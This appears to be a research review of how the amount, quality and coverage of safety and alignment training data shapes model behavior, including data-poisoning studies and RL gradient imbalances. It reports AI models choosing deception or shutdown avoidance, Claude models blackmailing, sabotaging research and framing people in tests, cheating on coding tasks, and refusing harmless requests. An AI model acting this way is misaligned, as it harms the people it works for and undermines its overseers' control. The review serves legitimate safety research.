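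A single rule can still have a threshold. Gu and colleagues mixed web text with examples of calculating the slope of a line between two random points. Small models again learned almost nothing below a critical mixing ratio, even though every example used the same calculation. The behavior for agents may have been hard to teach for a similar reason. The relevant difference is therefore how much capacity a lesson needs relative to how much it lowers the loss. Whether the lesson is a fact or a rule is only a rough guide to this.

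The other reason is competition within the same context. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose $n$ examples show one behavior in a given context and $m$ examples show a different one. A model that can't tell the examples apart should then give the first behavior a probability of

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If a rare phrase appears only in the planted documents, $m$ is zero and the ideal probability is 100%, however much other data there is. If 250 planted examples share a context with 100,000 conflicting ones, it is about 0.25%. Conflicting examples can therefore explain why a lesson without a rare cue depends on its share of the data, but not why models failed to memorize the fictional biographies, which web text didn't contradict.

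*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured such a lesson, a general preference for one of two named entities. A 65-million-parameter model trained without planted text favored the intended entity 55.3% of the time. Planted text raised this by 3.0 percentage points at 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%, with no sudden threshold. SFT reduced the largest shift to 7.4 points, and an even smaller part of the effect remained in larger models.

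Damage to a model's general performance also depends on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law in the corrupted share. It appeared in ordinary text, like the preference and unlike the response to a rare phrase.

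### What this implies for safety data

None of these experiments varied the share of ordinary safety data in a large mixture, so applying their results to safety training is an inference. Whether the results hold there probably depends on which safety behavior a developer wants to teach.

Refusing openly dangerous requests is fairly close to following a rule triggered by a cue, because such requests are often easy to recognize and little of the other post-training data shows a model complying with them. The number of examples should then matter more than their share. Olmo 3 has roughly 90,000 safety prompts, far more than the few hundred examples that taught the simple rules above, so their 4% share is not in itself a reason to expect crowding out. The comparison is loose, though, because dangerous requests vary much more than a fixed phrase does, and a model that relies on surface wording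 can miss new ones.

A model has to be honest about failed tasks during ordinary coding, research and conversation, where no rare cue marks the need for honesty and most of the training data teaches other things. Examples unrelated to honesty wouldn't directly oppose the honesty examples. But if some of the coding data shows a model reporting success without checking, those examples compete with the safety data in the same context. Adding more such coding examples would weaken the lesson even if the number of honesty examples stayed the same. In RL, differences in gradient size between tasks could add to the problem.

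Some safety knowledge is more like the biographies. To recognize a dangerous combination of medicines, for example, a model has to know about those particular medicines, and learning about others may not help much. The critical frequency falls as models grow, so small models are more likely to miss such facts, and a small model's failure to learn them is weak evidence that a larger one will fail.

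A developer could test whether a behavior depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data by keeping the number fixed and increasing the other data tenfold. The behavior should survive if it depends on the number and weaken if it depends on the share. The developer would need to use ordinary prompts as well as obviously dangerous ones, and repeat the test at several model sizes. Experiments that add alignment documents to pretraining come closer to this test than the poisoning studies do, because the behavior they aim for does not depend on a secret cue.

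## How small amounts of alignment data fare in large training runs

Alignment data here means documents or conversations that show an AI acting as its developers intend. Several research groups have added it to a training run and measured how the finished model behaves. In one experiment, training on a mix with 1% alignment data changed behavior a great deal. In another, the model still misbehaved even though general safety examples made up 80% of the data.

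### One percent of pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version also received synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. A second version received similar documents in which the AI behaves badly. A third was trained on the ordinary data after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.

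The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The figures are percentages of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
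|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding 1% of good examples worked better than filtering out about 9% of the pretraining data. But that 1% was roughly 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AI, or about 2,800 for each of the 2,671 questions. By comparison, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple rule in the poisoning experiments.

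The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the model did more than memorize answers to the scenarios in its documents. It is weaker evidence that the model would behave well in general. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on similar themes, and midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the format. A model could score well by learning that the AI in such texts picks the more obedient-sounding option. The models were also too weak for tests that require using tools to carry out a misaligned plan.

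All versions then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by preference tuning. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The effect of the documents therefore survived post-training, and the safety conversations did not make up for the lack of them in the ordinary model. Those conversations mostly taught the model to handle harmful requests from users, while the test was about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. *Alignment Pretraining* attributes to this mismatch a slight increase in misaligned choices during post-training in the model that had started out best.

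Two more versions received only 500 million tokens of the good documents, late in training. One received them throughout the 50 billion tokens of midtraining, which was enough to produce most of the benefit. The other received them after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. After post-training, the second version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that received 11 times as many documents over the whole of training.

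Comparing these two late versions nearly tests whether the number of examples or their share of the data matters, because both were trained on the same documents mixed with very different amounts of other text (50 billion tokens and 500 million). Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect in the version with less other text. Crowding out could explain this difference, but so could recency, since the documents came at the very end of that version's training. The trend was much less clear after post-training.

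Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% in both versions that added them late. The largest drops were on easy science questions and physical common sense, which each fell 11 points in the version with documents throughout. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for part of these drops.

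### Better examples for Claude

Anthropic's experiments used much stronger models and tests in which the model acts on its own. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether safety training or other training had accidentally taught Claude 4 models to blackmail, but they attributed the behavior mostly to gaps in what safety training covered. They think these gaps left the models to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining, in part because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behavior to the Claude character, while the model's picture of AIs in general still came from pretraining, including science fiction.

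They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The figures are averages over the three tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, plain good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
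| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain dataset had about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI passed up an opportunity to misbehave much like those in the tests, yet training on it helped only a little. To get better answers, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions encouraging it to think about its values, then deleted those instructions before training on the answers. A subset of the measurements gave similar results when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement came from the answers rather than the amount of data.

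The advice dataset is less like the tests. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI only talks it through with them. The dataset matched the results of a test-like dataset 28 times its size and gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios can improve a model's test results without fixing its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from them.

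The advice data worked mostly because of its final editing step, in which a new instance of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it wants from the model. Without that step, training on the advice data left misaligned behavior at 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misaligned behavior only to 2%.

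Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by generic conversations. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models learned different values from identical alignment fine-tuning when earlier documents had given different explanations of how they should behave.

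### Whether later training removes the effect

A model usually goes through a lot of capability training after it is trained on alignment documents. Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on several versions of a small Claude model and found that those trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage. But they used only RL environments that target harmlessness, so the result shows that alignment documents and safety RL work well together, not that the documents' effect would survive capability training alone.

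OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) comes closer to that test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI from *Alignment Pretraining*, or about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither kind. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

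On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. On most of the chat tests, including those for deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

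The multiple-choice differences survived capability training, which suggests that the training did not simply erase the documents' effect. The model seems to have kept the lesson but not applied it to conversations and agent tasks, which is a failure of coverage rather than crowding out. Some erosion may still have occurred, since the harm from the bad documents partly faded during RL. Oddly, the bad documents also helped on some tests. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behavior from RL more efficiently. In the original experiment, too, the model trained on bad documents ended up better than the ordinary one after post-training.

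Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap between knowing a rule and following it in their ship-trading task. When they taught the task through SFT on ambiguous examples, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points over a control model. When they used RL on the same ambiguous task, without letting the model reason first, the increase was only 8 points. Models that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

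In a smaller experiment, the effect of the alignment data disappeared after further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the two models scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%.

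This forgetting contrasts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect lasted through millions of conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* started from base models. The number of documents may also matter, since they used 3,000, a tiny fraction of the 7.5 million in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their original comparison between documents and conversations was also uneven, because the copy trained on documents learned from 5.1 million tokens and the copy trained on conversations learned from 0.19 million.

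### Changing the share of safety data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can train many copies of a model with different shares of safety data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and raised the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. As the general data increased, both the gain in safety and the loss of general ability shrank. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the model saw the safety examples equally often, and the shrinking safety gain is consistent with crowding out.

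It could also mean the model was becoming less inclined to refuse everything. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) measured both kinds of error in a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%, or from about 200 general examples to 2,700.

| Share of general data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
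|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

These tests used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, so the fall from 100% to 93.8% is a single request, and the rise in wrongful refusals at the end is two. Increasing the general data more than tenfold therefore did little measurable damage to refusals of harmful requests, and it made the model much more useful. In a larger test with 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests, a released version with 48% general data refused 97.2% of the harmful requests and 9.2% of the harmless ones.

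Safe models often become less safe when users fine-tune them for ordinary tasks, but including a small share of safety data can prevent this. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that 10% was enough to retain safety. Where possible, half of its synthetic safety data consisted of "difficult" cases, because random sampling would have included few of them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety data during safety training itself. Larger shares made models somewhat safer immediately and much better at staying safe through later fine-tuning. At very high shares, immediate safety stopped improving and general performance fell noticeably.

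The same small share of safety data can have opposite effects depending on which examples it contains. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, coding and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task, from the public datasets BeaverTails and Aegis. They then measured the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the tasks.

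| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by topic | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx selection | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7 | 57.3 | 83.1 |
| Aegis, DataRx selection | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

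Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. In a separate test on mathematics, a larger share of BeaverTails reduced safety further. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Even with Aegis, choosing the longest answers turned a large improvement into a large loss, perhaps because relatively little of a long answer signals refusal. A larger share of Aegis also sometimes raised the rate of unsafe answers, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples.

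DataRx selects requests for which the model's own answer is furthest from the dataset's refusal, measured in the model's internal states. It considers only refusals of harmful requests, so its advantage over random sampling comes partly from that filter. For Llama with BeaverTails, filtering for refusals and balancing the topics account for most of the improvement.

In a simpler comparison, Zhang and colleagues isolated the value of choosing requests the model gets wrong. They split harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its target. Training on the answered requests made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. The error factor explains why, since a refusal the model already gives produces little gradient. A large dataset made up mostly of such examples can therefore still provide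 a weak signal.

### Examples from the right situation

General safety data can also fail because it doesn't cover the situation where the model goes wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 answers that were good advice in their original context. In one dataset, the answers encouraged scientists to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. In another dataset, advice about selecting farm animals by sex led the models to give discriminatory advice about people.

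Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. It weakened but persisted when they reworded the test questions to remove the words that triggered it most. The models' internal representations of the two kinds of question were very similar before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in the same direction. When the researchers made the representations less similar during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings.

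Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help with the privacy problem, even when they made up 80% of the data. Adding good answers to privacy questions helped steadily more as the number rose from 10 to 250, and 50 of them, about 5% of the data, were enough to bring misalignment back to its level before fine-tuning.

The comparison favors the privacy examples, which came from the same set of questions as the test. A developer would first have to discover that advice about research data affects advice about apps. General safety tests are unlikely to reveal this effect, because the models' scores on them hardly changed.

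Baines and colleagues found that descriptions of good behavior are a poor substitute for examples of it. The charter in their trading task had seven clauses. They fine-tuned models on examples of five and covered the other two only in midtraining. Every model learned the first five perfectly, with or without midtraining. For the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

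A repeat of the experiment used an invented programming language. Midtraining documents taught eight unusual rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. Every model tested came to use the other four less during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on part of what a model learned in midtraining can therefore weaken the rest, even when none of the examples is meant to teach the opposite.

### Amount, quality and coverage

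Adding data helped most when the data was already good. Besides the gain from increasing reasoned examples from 30 to 85 million tokens, Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as the corpus of constitutional documents grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller corpora also differed somewhat in content. In the trading task, by contrast, Baines and colleagues found that varying midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens changed behavior less than changing the makeup of 8,192 fine-tuning examples. Midtraining had no effect on their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens.

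The evidence for quality is cleaner because Kutasov et al. and Zhang et al. changed the answers or the selection while keeping the amount of data about the same. But quality and coverage overlap, because an answer that explains why blackmail is wrong also bears on sabotage and fraud, while one that merely avoids blackmail may teach nothing about either. This may be why 3 million tokens of advice did so well without any test-like scenarios.

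Gaps in coverage best explain the cases where plenty of safety data failed: the privacy questions, the rules that were never demonstrated, the agent tests at OpenAI and the blackmail by Claude 4. In the privacy experiment, 4,000 safety examples were less effective than 50 examples from the right domain, so a larger share of safety data would probably not have solved the problem.

There is much less evidence that other data crowds out alignment data. None of these experiments compared training on a mixture with training on the alignment data alone at equal exposure to that data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* comes closest because it uses a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples, but its general examples all show a model complying with requests. Those examples may have weakened refusal by teaching the model to comply, so the cause may have been conflict between the two kinds of data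 rather than the amount of general data.

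## Unequal gradients between tasks in reinforcement learning

One task's gradient can be several times as long as another's, so tasks with the same number of prompts can have unequal influence on a model. Wu and colleagues measured this imbalance in RL. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a common RL method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group. One set of runs covered programming, competition problems from the MATH dataset, financial questions about tables, and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Another set covered basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder problems of DeepScaleR. Within each set, every batch sampled the tasks with equal probability.

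### How large the differences are

In the 7B model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for code than for MATH, and up to 33 times larger for arithmetic than for harder mathematics. The gradients themselves were up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times longer, respectively.

The usual way of measuring a gradient's length would have exaggerated it. Training estimates the true gradient $g$ from a batch of $B$ samples, and the estimate $\hat g$ contains sampling noise, which adds to its length:

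$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{B}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single sample. With billions of parameters, the noise term can be larger than the true gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it averages out of the inner product. To save computation, they used only the last attention block. In the 3B model, the first and middle blocks gave the same ranking of tasks.

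Wu and colleagues tested whether tasks with longer gradients also had more left to gain, which might make the imbalance harmless. They measured how much each task's average reward rose from the steps before a given point in training to the steps after it. Code had the longest gradients and some of the smallest gains. Among the three mathematics tasks, arithmetic had the smallest gains after half of training, yet its gradient stayed the longest.

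They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a minimum of 10% for each task. The figures are average test accuracies in percent.

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient size | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
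| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Sampling by gradient size did worse in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are probably noise. At a milder setting, where the sampling probabilities were almost equal, the Llama model averaged 43.7 on the four tasks, against 46.6 for equal sampling. Two nearly identical procedures differed by about three points, more than all but one of the differences in the table.

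Even a clear result would have shown only that gradient size is a poor guide to where extra training helps, not that the imbalance under equal sampling had harmed the small-gradient tasks. Testing for that harm would require comparing the mixed model with one trained on MATH alone, and Wu and colleagues ran no single-task controls.

They also leave open whether the imbalance occurs in pretraining or SFT. Some imbalance seems likely in SFT, where Xia and colleagues found that longer answers have smaller gradients, but we can't tell from this how much gradients differ between tasks or whether the difference does any harm.

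### Where the differences come from

GRPO gives answer $i$ in a group the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the rewards, so a task scored from 0 to 100 has no more influence than one scored from 0 to 1. Some variants leave this division out, because it gives too much weight to some prompts within a task. *GoLongRL* (2026) shows that the size of a task's gradient then depends mainly on how much rewards vary between answers to the same prompt. According to *OneThinker* (2025), pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics then dominate the small-range rewards for locating objects in images.

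Reward scale can't explain the imbalance that Wu and colleagues found, because they used the standard version. Larger advantages went with longer gradients within a task, but tasks with the same average advantage had gradients of very different lengths. Neither average reward nor the length of prompts and answers accounted for the difference. The remaining explanation is how sharply the probability of an answer changes with the parameters, which the derivation in *GoLongRL* assumes to be similar everywhere.

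Wu and colleagues offer a partial explanation from optimization theory. For a loss $L$ with minimum $L^*$, under certain smoothness conditions,

$$2\mu_L \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2}{L - L^*} \le 2\beta_L$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\beta_L$ describe how sharply the loss curves. Within one task, the squared gradient therefore roughly tracks the remaining room for improvement. Another task can have different constants, so a sharply curved loss can produce a long gradient even when little improvement remains. This would fit arithmetic, on which the 7B model reached 99% accuracy.

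Two other differences are easier to see in training logs. One is the share of prompts that provide no training signal because all their answers earn the same reward. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) found that this share varies greatly between tasks, so tasks with equal sampling weights can contribute very unequally. Suppose a model answers each safety prompt correctly 98% of the time and each coding prompt correctly 50% of the time. With 16 answers per prompt, 72% of safety prompts will get only correct answers, while almost every coding prompt will get both correct and incorrect ones. If the developer discards prompts whose answers all earn the same reward and refills the batch from the same equal mix of safety and coding prompts, safety's share of the batch falls from 50% to about 22%.

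The other source of unequal gradients is answer length. Many implementations average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives tasks with long answers more weight. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge answers in mathematics, code and safety. When their model learned from one specialist per domain, 63% of the tokens it generated were for mathematics and only 15% were for safety.

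### How size alone can hurt a task

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients from a model's reasoning tokens and its tool-use tokens were nearly orthogonal, and concluded that averaging them forces a compromise that is worse for both. But orthogonal gradients don't interfere to first order, so averaging only halves the smaller one, as its weight in the mixture implies.

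The extra loss comes from rules that apply to the combined gradient. One is norm clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit. Take two tasks with equal weights and orthogonal gradients of lengths 5.7 and 1. Their average has length

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{5.7^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.9$$

and the small task's component is 0.50. Clipping to a length of 1 multiplies everything by about 0.35, which cuts the small task's component to about 0.17. Under plain gradient descent, the small task now makes about a third of the progress per step that it would have made without clipping. If both gradients had been of length 1, their average would have been about 0.7 long and the clip would not have applied.

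Wu and colleagues clipped gradients at a length of 1.0, but this may not have mattered much in their runs. Their plots for the 3B model show gradient lengths of up to about 0.1 for one attention block. If all 36 blocks had gradients that large, the combined gradient would have a length of about 0.6, which is below the limit. Clipping may still have had an effect, though, because it acts on the noisy gradient, which is longer than the true one.

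A shared learning rate can do more damage than clipping. Suppose each task has its own parameter $x$ and a loss of $\beta x^2/2$, and one task's $\beta$ is 33 times the other's. At equal loss, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large. A learning rate that solves the task with the larger $\beta$ in one step moves the other task only 1/33 of the way to its minimum. After 33 steps, this second task still has about 36% of the distance left, although it could have finished in one step with its own learning rate. This is crowding out in the strict sense, because exposure is the same in both cases.

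Adam changes both examples. It divides each parameter's update by that parameter's typical gradient size, which largely corrects the imbalance if the tasks use separate parameters. If the gradients are spread over the same parameters, Adam shrinks the combined gradient much as clipping does. In a step of length 1, the small task's component is then again about 0.17, compared with 0.71 if the two gradients had been equally long. Clipping every batch by the same factor has almost no effect under Adam, because it shrinks the gradient and its typical size equally. Clipping matters only when some batches are clipped more than others.

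### Mixed training compared with specialists

Several 2026 studies include the comparison missing from Wu and colleagues' work. *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on five domains, including safety, using a variant of GRPO. Ding and colleagues compared their joint run, which had equal amounts of each domain in every batch, with four specialists. The first two columns of figures are test scores. The last is the mixed model's improvement over the starting model as a percentage of the specialist's.

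| Study | Domain | Specialist | Mixed | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mathematics | 64.7 | 60.5 | 74% |
| | Code | 34.8 | 29.9 | 68% |
| | Science | 43.7 | 43.1 | 93% |
| | Tool use | 61.8 | 56.4 | 63% |
| | Safety | 71.5 | 71.3 | 99% |
| Ding and colleagues | Mathematics | 66.8 | 64.8 | 91% |
| | Code | 52.7 | 48.6 | 82% |
| | Question answering | 63.3 | 62.1 | 55% |
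| | Creative writing | 86.2 | 87.0 | 119% |

Code scores fell by between four and five points in both studies, even though code had the largest gradients of the four tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The models and datasets differ, so code's gradients may have been smaller here, but the result is a reason not to assume that the task with the largest gradients benefits most from joint training.

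Safety lost the least of any domain in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Its score averages two tests, one based on the BeaverTails safety dataset and one on safety in scientific questions. The score rose from 60.5 to 71.3 in mixed training, and the 0.2-point gap to the specialist is well within the noise. The specialists may have seen more examples from their own domain, which would make the small gap for safety more impressive.

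The comparison by Ding and colleagues slightly favors the specialists, because they chose each specialist's checkpoint by its validation score in its own domain, but the mixed model's by its average score across all four domains. They also ran each experiment only once, so the differences of about a point could be noise.

Su and colleagues found a larger gap for safety, though in a different task. Their models judged which of two answers was better, so they learned to recognize safe behavior rather than to behave safely. On the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, a specialist based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 84.7% and the mixed model 76.2%. The safety gaps on two other benchmarks were 2.2 and 0.5 points. With a different starting model, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mixed model scored half a point higher than the specialist on RewardBench 2 safety. Mixing therefore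 doesn't consistently weaken safety judgment, and the largest gap in the Qwen 2.5 results was in mathematics, at 15.9 points on RewardBench 2.

Su and colleagues also added the domains one at a time. Training the distilled model on mathematics alone lowered its accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.9% to 68.9%, and adding code lowered it to 68.0%. Adding safety data then raised safety accuracy to 82.2%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 94.0% to 92.6%.

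In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. The model trained on all four domains together fell clearly behind the models trained on a single domain, except in code, where the gap was smaller. In a 30-billion-parameter model, mixed training lowered the code score from 33.1 to 26.0, so it damaged an existing skill rather than crowding one out.

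Training on one domain after another isn't clearly better than mixing them. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that sequential training caused forgetting and limited how much a model could gain from the later domain, especially when mathematics came first. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer MiniMax gives the erosion of earlier skills as a reason to mix reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general prompts within every RL stage. Others train separate models and merge them, an approach that *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares with mixed training.

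### Interference from one step to the next

Gradient size and direction at a single moment may miss harm that arises over several steps. Lin and colleagues looked for cases in which one update undoes part of the previous one. For each token $i$ in a set of mathematics answers, let $u_i$ be the change in its log-probability after one update and $d_i$ the change after the next. Their measure of backtracking is

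$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,u_i<0} (-u_i)\max(d_i, 0)$$

The measure counts only tokens that the first update made less likely and the second made more likely again. If the first lowers a token's log-probability by 0.020 and the second raises it by 0.015, the second update has undone three quarters of the change. This can happen even when the two tasks' gradients are orthogonal at the starting point, because orthogonal changes to the parameters can still affect the same output probabilities.

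To test the measure, Lin and colleagues made 32 pairs of updates to Qwen3 4B, each a mathematics update followed by a chat update. They measured damage as the rise in loss on separate mathematics answers during the chat update. Backtracking had a rank correlation of 0.40 with damage (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Gradient conflict at the starting point had a correlation of −0.19 when measured over all the parameters in the test and −0.22 module by module.

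This supports looking beyond a single step, but the evidence is weak. Each update used only two prompts and changed only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the parameters. When all four answers to a prompt earned the same reward, the update reinforced them all equally, whereas ordinary GRPO would have ignored them. A higher loss on sampled answers also doesn't necessarily mean the model solves fewer problems.

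If the effect is real, it could matter for rare safety examples, because many updates for other tasks come between one safety example and the next. In the small networks studied by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, updates for common tasks erased progress on a rare task between its examples.

### Where in the network tasks interfere

Ding and colleagues tried to locate the interference by comparing neurons across their four specialists. In each layer, they took the 10% of neurons that training had changed most. For any two domains, the neurons in both sets made up less than 19% of the neurons in at least one set. Random sets would overlap by about 5%, so the domains shared more neurons than chance would predict but mostly changed different ones. This separation should let Adam correct part of any imbalance.

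Domains can still interfere by using the same neurons. Ding and colleagues compared the most active neurons instead and found a 51.5% overlap between mathematics and question answering. Among the neurons that both domains had changed heavily, the changes tended to oppose each other in layers 3 to 6 and to agree in layers 14 to 21.

They tested this account on the model they had trained on one domain after another, in which training on question answering had lowered mathematics accuracy. Undoing the later changes in 1.3% of the neurons, chosen by shared activity, size of change and opposing direction, recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy. Undoing changes in the same number of random neurons recovered none. Undoing a broader selection of changes, including some to attention weights, recovered 57.4% with little effect on question answering. This is evidence about forgetting in sequential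 training, and the gaps in mixed training may not be caused by the same neurons.

The effects of prompts on each other can also cancel out. Yu and colleagues found that some pairs of prompts helped each other and others interfered, but the total effect was close to zero.

### What to log for a safety task

Only two of the experiments that compared mixed training with specialists included safety, those by Yu and colleagues and by Su and colleagues. One found almost no gap in safety scores, and the other found gaps that depended on the model and benchmark. Neither shows whether differences in gradient size caused the gaps. Wu and colleagues measured gradient size directly but had no safety task, so we don't know whether safety gradients in RL are usually small.

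A developer could find out by using the split-batch method to estimate the true length of each task's gradient, and by recording the length of the noisy gradient and the factor by which clipping shrinks it. The true length measures how strong the safety signal is, while the noisy length determines how much clipping and Adam reduce that signal. The developer could also record the share of safety prompts whose rewards vary, and safety's share of generated tokens, to see whether the signal is already small before any gradient is computed.

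Gradient directions are more useful when logged for each module than for the whole model. If the developer uses gradient surgery, which removes conflicting parts of gradients, the log should also include how much of the safety gradient remains. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) notes that protecting reasoning in this way can greatly reduce the safety gradient when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. To detect backtracking, the developer can keep a fixed set of safety prompts and answers and record how the answers' log-probabilities change after each update.

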